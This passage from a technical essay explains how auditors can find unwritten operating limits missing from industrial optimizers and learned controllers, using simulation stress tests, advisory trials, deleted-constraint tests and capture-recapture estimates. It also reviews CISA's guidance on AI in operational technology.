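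### Optimizing hard in simulation

In normal use, an optimizer may stay clear of an unwritten limit because prices are moderate or a written limit stops it first. Auditors can set extreme prices and lift written limits in a simulator, then show operators the results.

Operators first need to know that the model responds sensibly to the settings, because otherwise the plans they review would be meaningless. When Luo and colleagues trained prediction models on the old controller's uniform records, the models' predictions often didn't depend on the controller's actions at all. The models still fitted the records well because those actions had hardly varied. The researchers therefore wrote tests based on their knowledge of the equipment. One test started with the chillers' temperature setting at 42°F and measured how much each model's predicted energy use changed when the setting moved half a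 degree up or down.

Auditors can then raise prices severalfold, remove the penalties that discourage large moves, and delete each written limit in turn. Deleting a written limit exposes any unwritten limits it was hiding. On the column with the 90-unit pump, deleting the pump limit makes the optimizer choose a feed of 150 and steam of 30, and any operator would object that the column floods long before that.

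The optimizer has to solve the problem again for each limit deleted. The solvers that Vargan and colleagues tested took between 0.013 and 0.138 seconds per solution, so deleting all 58 limits one at a time would take less than ten seconds of solving. Reviewing the plans takes far longer, but reviewers can skip the many deletions that will not change the plan, such as deleting the column's boiler limit.

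The simulated plans should include start-ups and shutdowns, laid out over time. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads hazard studies, attributes 70 to 80 percent of major accidents to non-routine operation. It reports that when its studies missed a scenario, the client had usually declined to have start-up, shutdown and maintenance procedures reviewed.

Reviewers will still miss some hazards. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, report that studies done after accidents to see whether earlier hazard reviews had predicted them commonly find that reviewers had identified only half of the important scenarios. Reviewing an optimizer's plans is a different task, but it depends on the same kind of knowledge. A simulator built from the optimizer's own model won't help reviewers, because it is missing the same limits as the optimizer.

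### Running in advisory mode

In advisory mode, auditors can see how operators respond to recommendations in real conditions. They need the reason for each refusal, because operators also reject correct moves that are hard to understand. *Potential for Explainability in Industrially Deployed MPC* (Garg and Srinivasan, 2024) gives the example of a move on an upstream unit that benefits equipment downstream, and adds that such cases can still prompt designers to revisit the model.

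Operators may find nothing wrong during a trial even though the optimizer lacks a constraint. If they review 300 independent recommendations and object to none, the true share of dangerous ones could still be about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence, even if operators never miss one. Recommendations are also rarely independent. An optimizer that acts every five minutes produces 300 in 25 hours, nearly all for the same weather and feed. Auditors should therefore plan a trial long enough to cover the conditions that matter, such as each type of feed, a hot week, a cold week and a restart. If some of these don't occur, operators can review the optimizer's recommendations for them in simulation, and auditors should report that the plant has not tested those conditions.

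### Repeating the audit after a change

Management of change is a procedure for reviewing a modification before a company makes it. For an optimizer, the modifications that need review include new equipment, a new feed, a new objective and software changes such as a retrained model.

Auditors need to compare the new settings with the old ones, because the list of active limits can stay the same while the plant becomes unsafe. When the company replaces the column's 90-unit pump with a 100-unit one, pump capacity and purity remain the active limits, with the same multipliers, but the column starts to flood.

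Some changes are easy to overlook. Luo and colleagues describe how dirt and mineral deposits reduce a chiller's performance over months or years, until a cleaning restores it at once. Sensors drift, then jump when a technician recalibrates them. During the trials, engineers also made several changes to the software that passed the learned controller's decisions to the equipment. Even a change of season can call for a new check, because some cooling plants can run without compressors in cold weather, and different constraints apply when they do.

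When conditions change slowly, there may be no single event to trigger a review. The rise in sulfur at Richmond, for example, took 28 years. Comparing each month with the one before would have shown little, so auditors should compare current conditions with those at the last full audit. The company can set a threshold for each important condition, such as a 10 percent rise in sulfur, that triggers a review. It can also repeat the audit at fixed intervals, in case nobody measures an important condition.

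### Testing an audit by deleting known constraints

A company can measure how well its audit works by hiding constraints it already knows about. An engineer deletes 20 of them from a copy of the optimizer, a few at a time so that the plans stay realistic. The auditors don't know which constraints are gone and can't consult the documents that list them. If they recover 12, their detection rate is 60 percent. With only 20 deletions, the true rate could plausibly be between about 39 and 78 percent.

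The result also gives a rough estimate of how many genuine omissions remain. Suppose the same audit finds six genuine omissions. If the auditors found 60 percent of the genuine omissions too, there were originally 6 / 0.6 = 10, and four are still undiscovered.

This calculation comes from software testing. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) credits it to Mills, who proposed planting artificial errors in a program and counting how many the testers found. It works only if planted and real errors are equally easy to find, and the paper cites the objection that planted errors are much easier to find.

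The same objection applies to tests that delete known constraints. Somebody has already noticed and written down those constraints, and without some of them, such as a tank's capacity, the optimizer produces absurd plans. The test therefore probably overstates the detection rate for unwritten limits. The best constraints to delete are those that plant staff discovered late, through an override or a near miss, because they most resemble the ones still missing.

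It also helps to report scores for active and inactive constraints separately, because a high overall score could hide a complete failure on inactive ones. Deleting an active constraint changes the optimizer's plan immediately, so auditors can notice the change. Deleting an inactive constraint doesn't affect the plan until conditions change, so auditors can find the omission only by stress-testing the optimizer or asking directly about hazards.

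### Estimating what is missing from two lists

Another way to estimate the number of missing limits is to have two groups list a plant's limits independently. Suppose one group lists 40 and the other 30, and 20 limits appear on both lists. The first group found 20 of the second group's 30, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the limits, there are 60 in total. In general,

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

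where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared items. The two groups found 50 different limits between them, so about 10 are still missing.

Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to estimates of fish numbers in 1896 and waterfowl in 1930. They derive a more careful formula for two people who each try to find everything:

missing ≈ (n₁ − m + 1)(n₂ − m + 1) / m

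For the two lists, this gives 21 × 11 / 20, or about 12, with a standard deviation of about 6. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, compared six methods in simulated software inspections and preferred an older formula by Chapman, which gives 9.5 here. The choice of formula matters little next to the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

A larger error arises when some limits are harder to find than others. Suppose the plant really has 80 limits:

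| | Number of limits | First list | Second list | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 32 | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| Hard to find | 48 | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 80 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The lists have the same lengths and the same overlap as before, so the simple formula again gives 60, but 30 limits are missing instead of 10. The shared items are mostly easy ones, which makes both groups look more thorough than they are. Limits that neither group could find, such as the exchanger's minimum metal temperature at Longford, don't affect the estimate.

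Choosing groups with different knowledge reduces these shared blind spots, but it can make the formula greatly overestimate the number of missing limits. If one group is operators and the other is corrosion specialists, their lists may have almost nothing in common because each group covers its own field. It would be better to put operators and specialists in both groups and keep the groups apart until they finish.

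More lists also help. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents that software professionals at NASA had inspected. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be much too low. With four or more inspectors, they recommend a version that allows some errors to be harder to find than others.

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, dates the method's use in software inspections to 1992 and calls for more experience of applying it. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for a plant's operating limits. The closest example concerns hazards in military equipment. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, compared the hazard lists of two companies competing for a contract with the UK Ministry of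 Defence. The companies worked from the same requirements and the same safety standard, and both had experienced safety engineers. An independent safety auditor matched the lists halfway through the assessment, and another did so at the end without seeing the earlier results:

| | Company 1 | Company 2 | Shared | Found in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
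| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

By the end of the assessment, the estimate suggested that only about one hazard was missing. But the estimated total had fallen by almost a third during the assessment, even though the basic equipment was the same. The companies had revised their lists, and the auditors may have matched them differently. One company had listed "human error" where the other had three separate entries for stress, training and technical publications. Plant limits pose the same matching problem. "Don't feed more than 93" and "F + 3S must stay below 150" may describe one limit or two.

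People can agree that a hazard exists but disagree on how serious it is. The companies gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 shared hazards, but for two of the others, one company chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Caseley and colleagues found reasonable explanations for most of the differences, such as more toxic materials in one design. Two groups that list the same plant limit should therefore also compare their numbers and reasons.

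The most useful result was probably the list of items that only one company had found. These included ordinary hazards such as excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation, and the ministry told the winning company about some of the items it had probably missed. A high estimate gives a plant good reason to keep searching, though a low one doesn't justify stopping.

### What official guidance asks for

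*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives plant owners voluntary advice on using AI in systems that control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with agencies from the US and six other countries. It focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, so it clearly covers learned controllers. It states that owners may also apply the advice to statistical models and other logic-based automation.

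Several of CISA's recommendations match parts of an audit. It says owners should test an AI system on dedicated equipment, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the plant. They should also define safe operating bounds, log the system's inputs and outputs, and set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation. When the AI only gives advice, owners can put that advice through their existing change management process. CISA urges more caution when AI controls equipment directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

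The guidance comes closest to addressing unwritten constraints in a passage on data quality, where CISA warns that rare cases that matter for safety are difficult to capture and that capturing them requires operators' expertise. CISA also recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including their own senses, which could reveal a hazard that no sensor measures. It warns, too, that operators may lose manual skills.

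But CISA does not describe how to find unwritten limits, how to test whether a list of bounds is complete, or what to ask before relaxing a clamp. A company could set the column's safe operating bounds at a feed of 100 and steam of 30, log every decision, and have an automatic fallback ready, yet the column would still flood while the optimizer stayed within those bounds.

Technical standards offered little more help when CISA published the guidance in December 2025. The guidance describes international AI standards as designed broadly for office and business computing, and the three documents it lists from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute are about cybersecurity. Tampering with an optimizer's limits is a real danger, but protecting the list from attackers does not add the limits missing from it.
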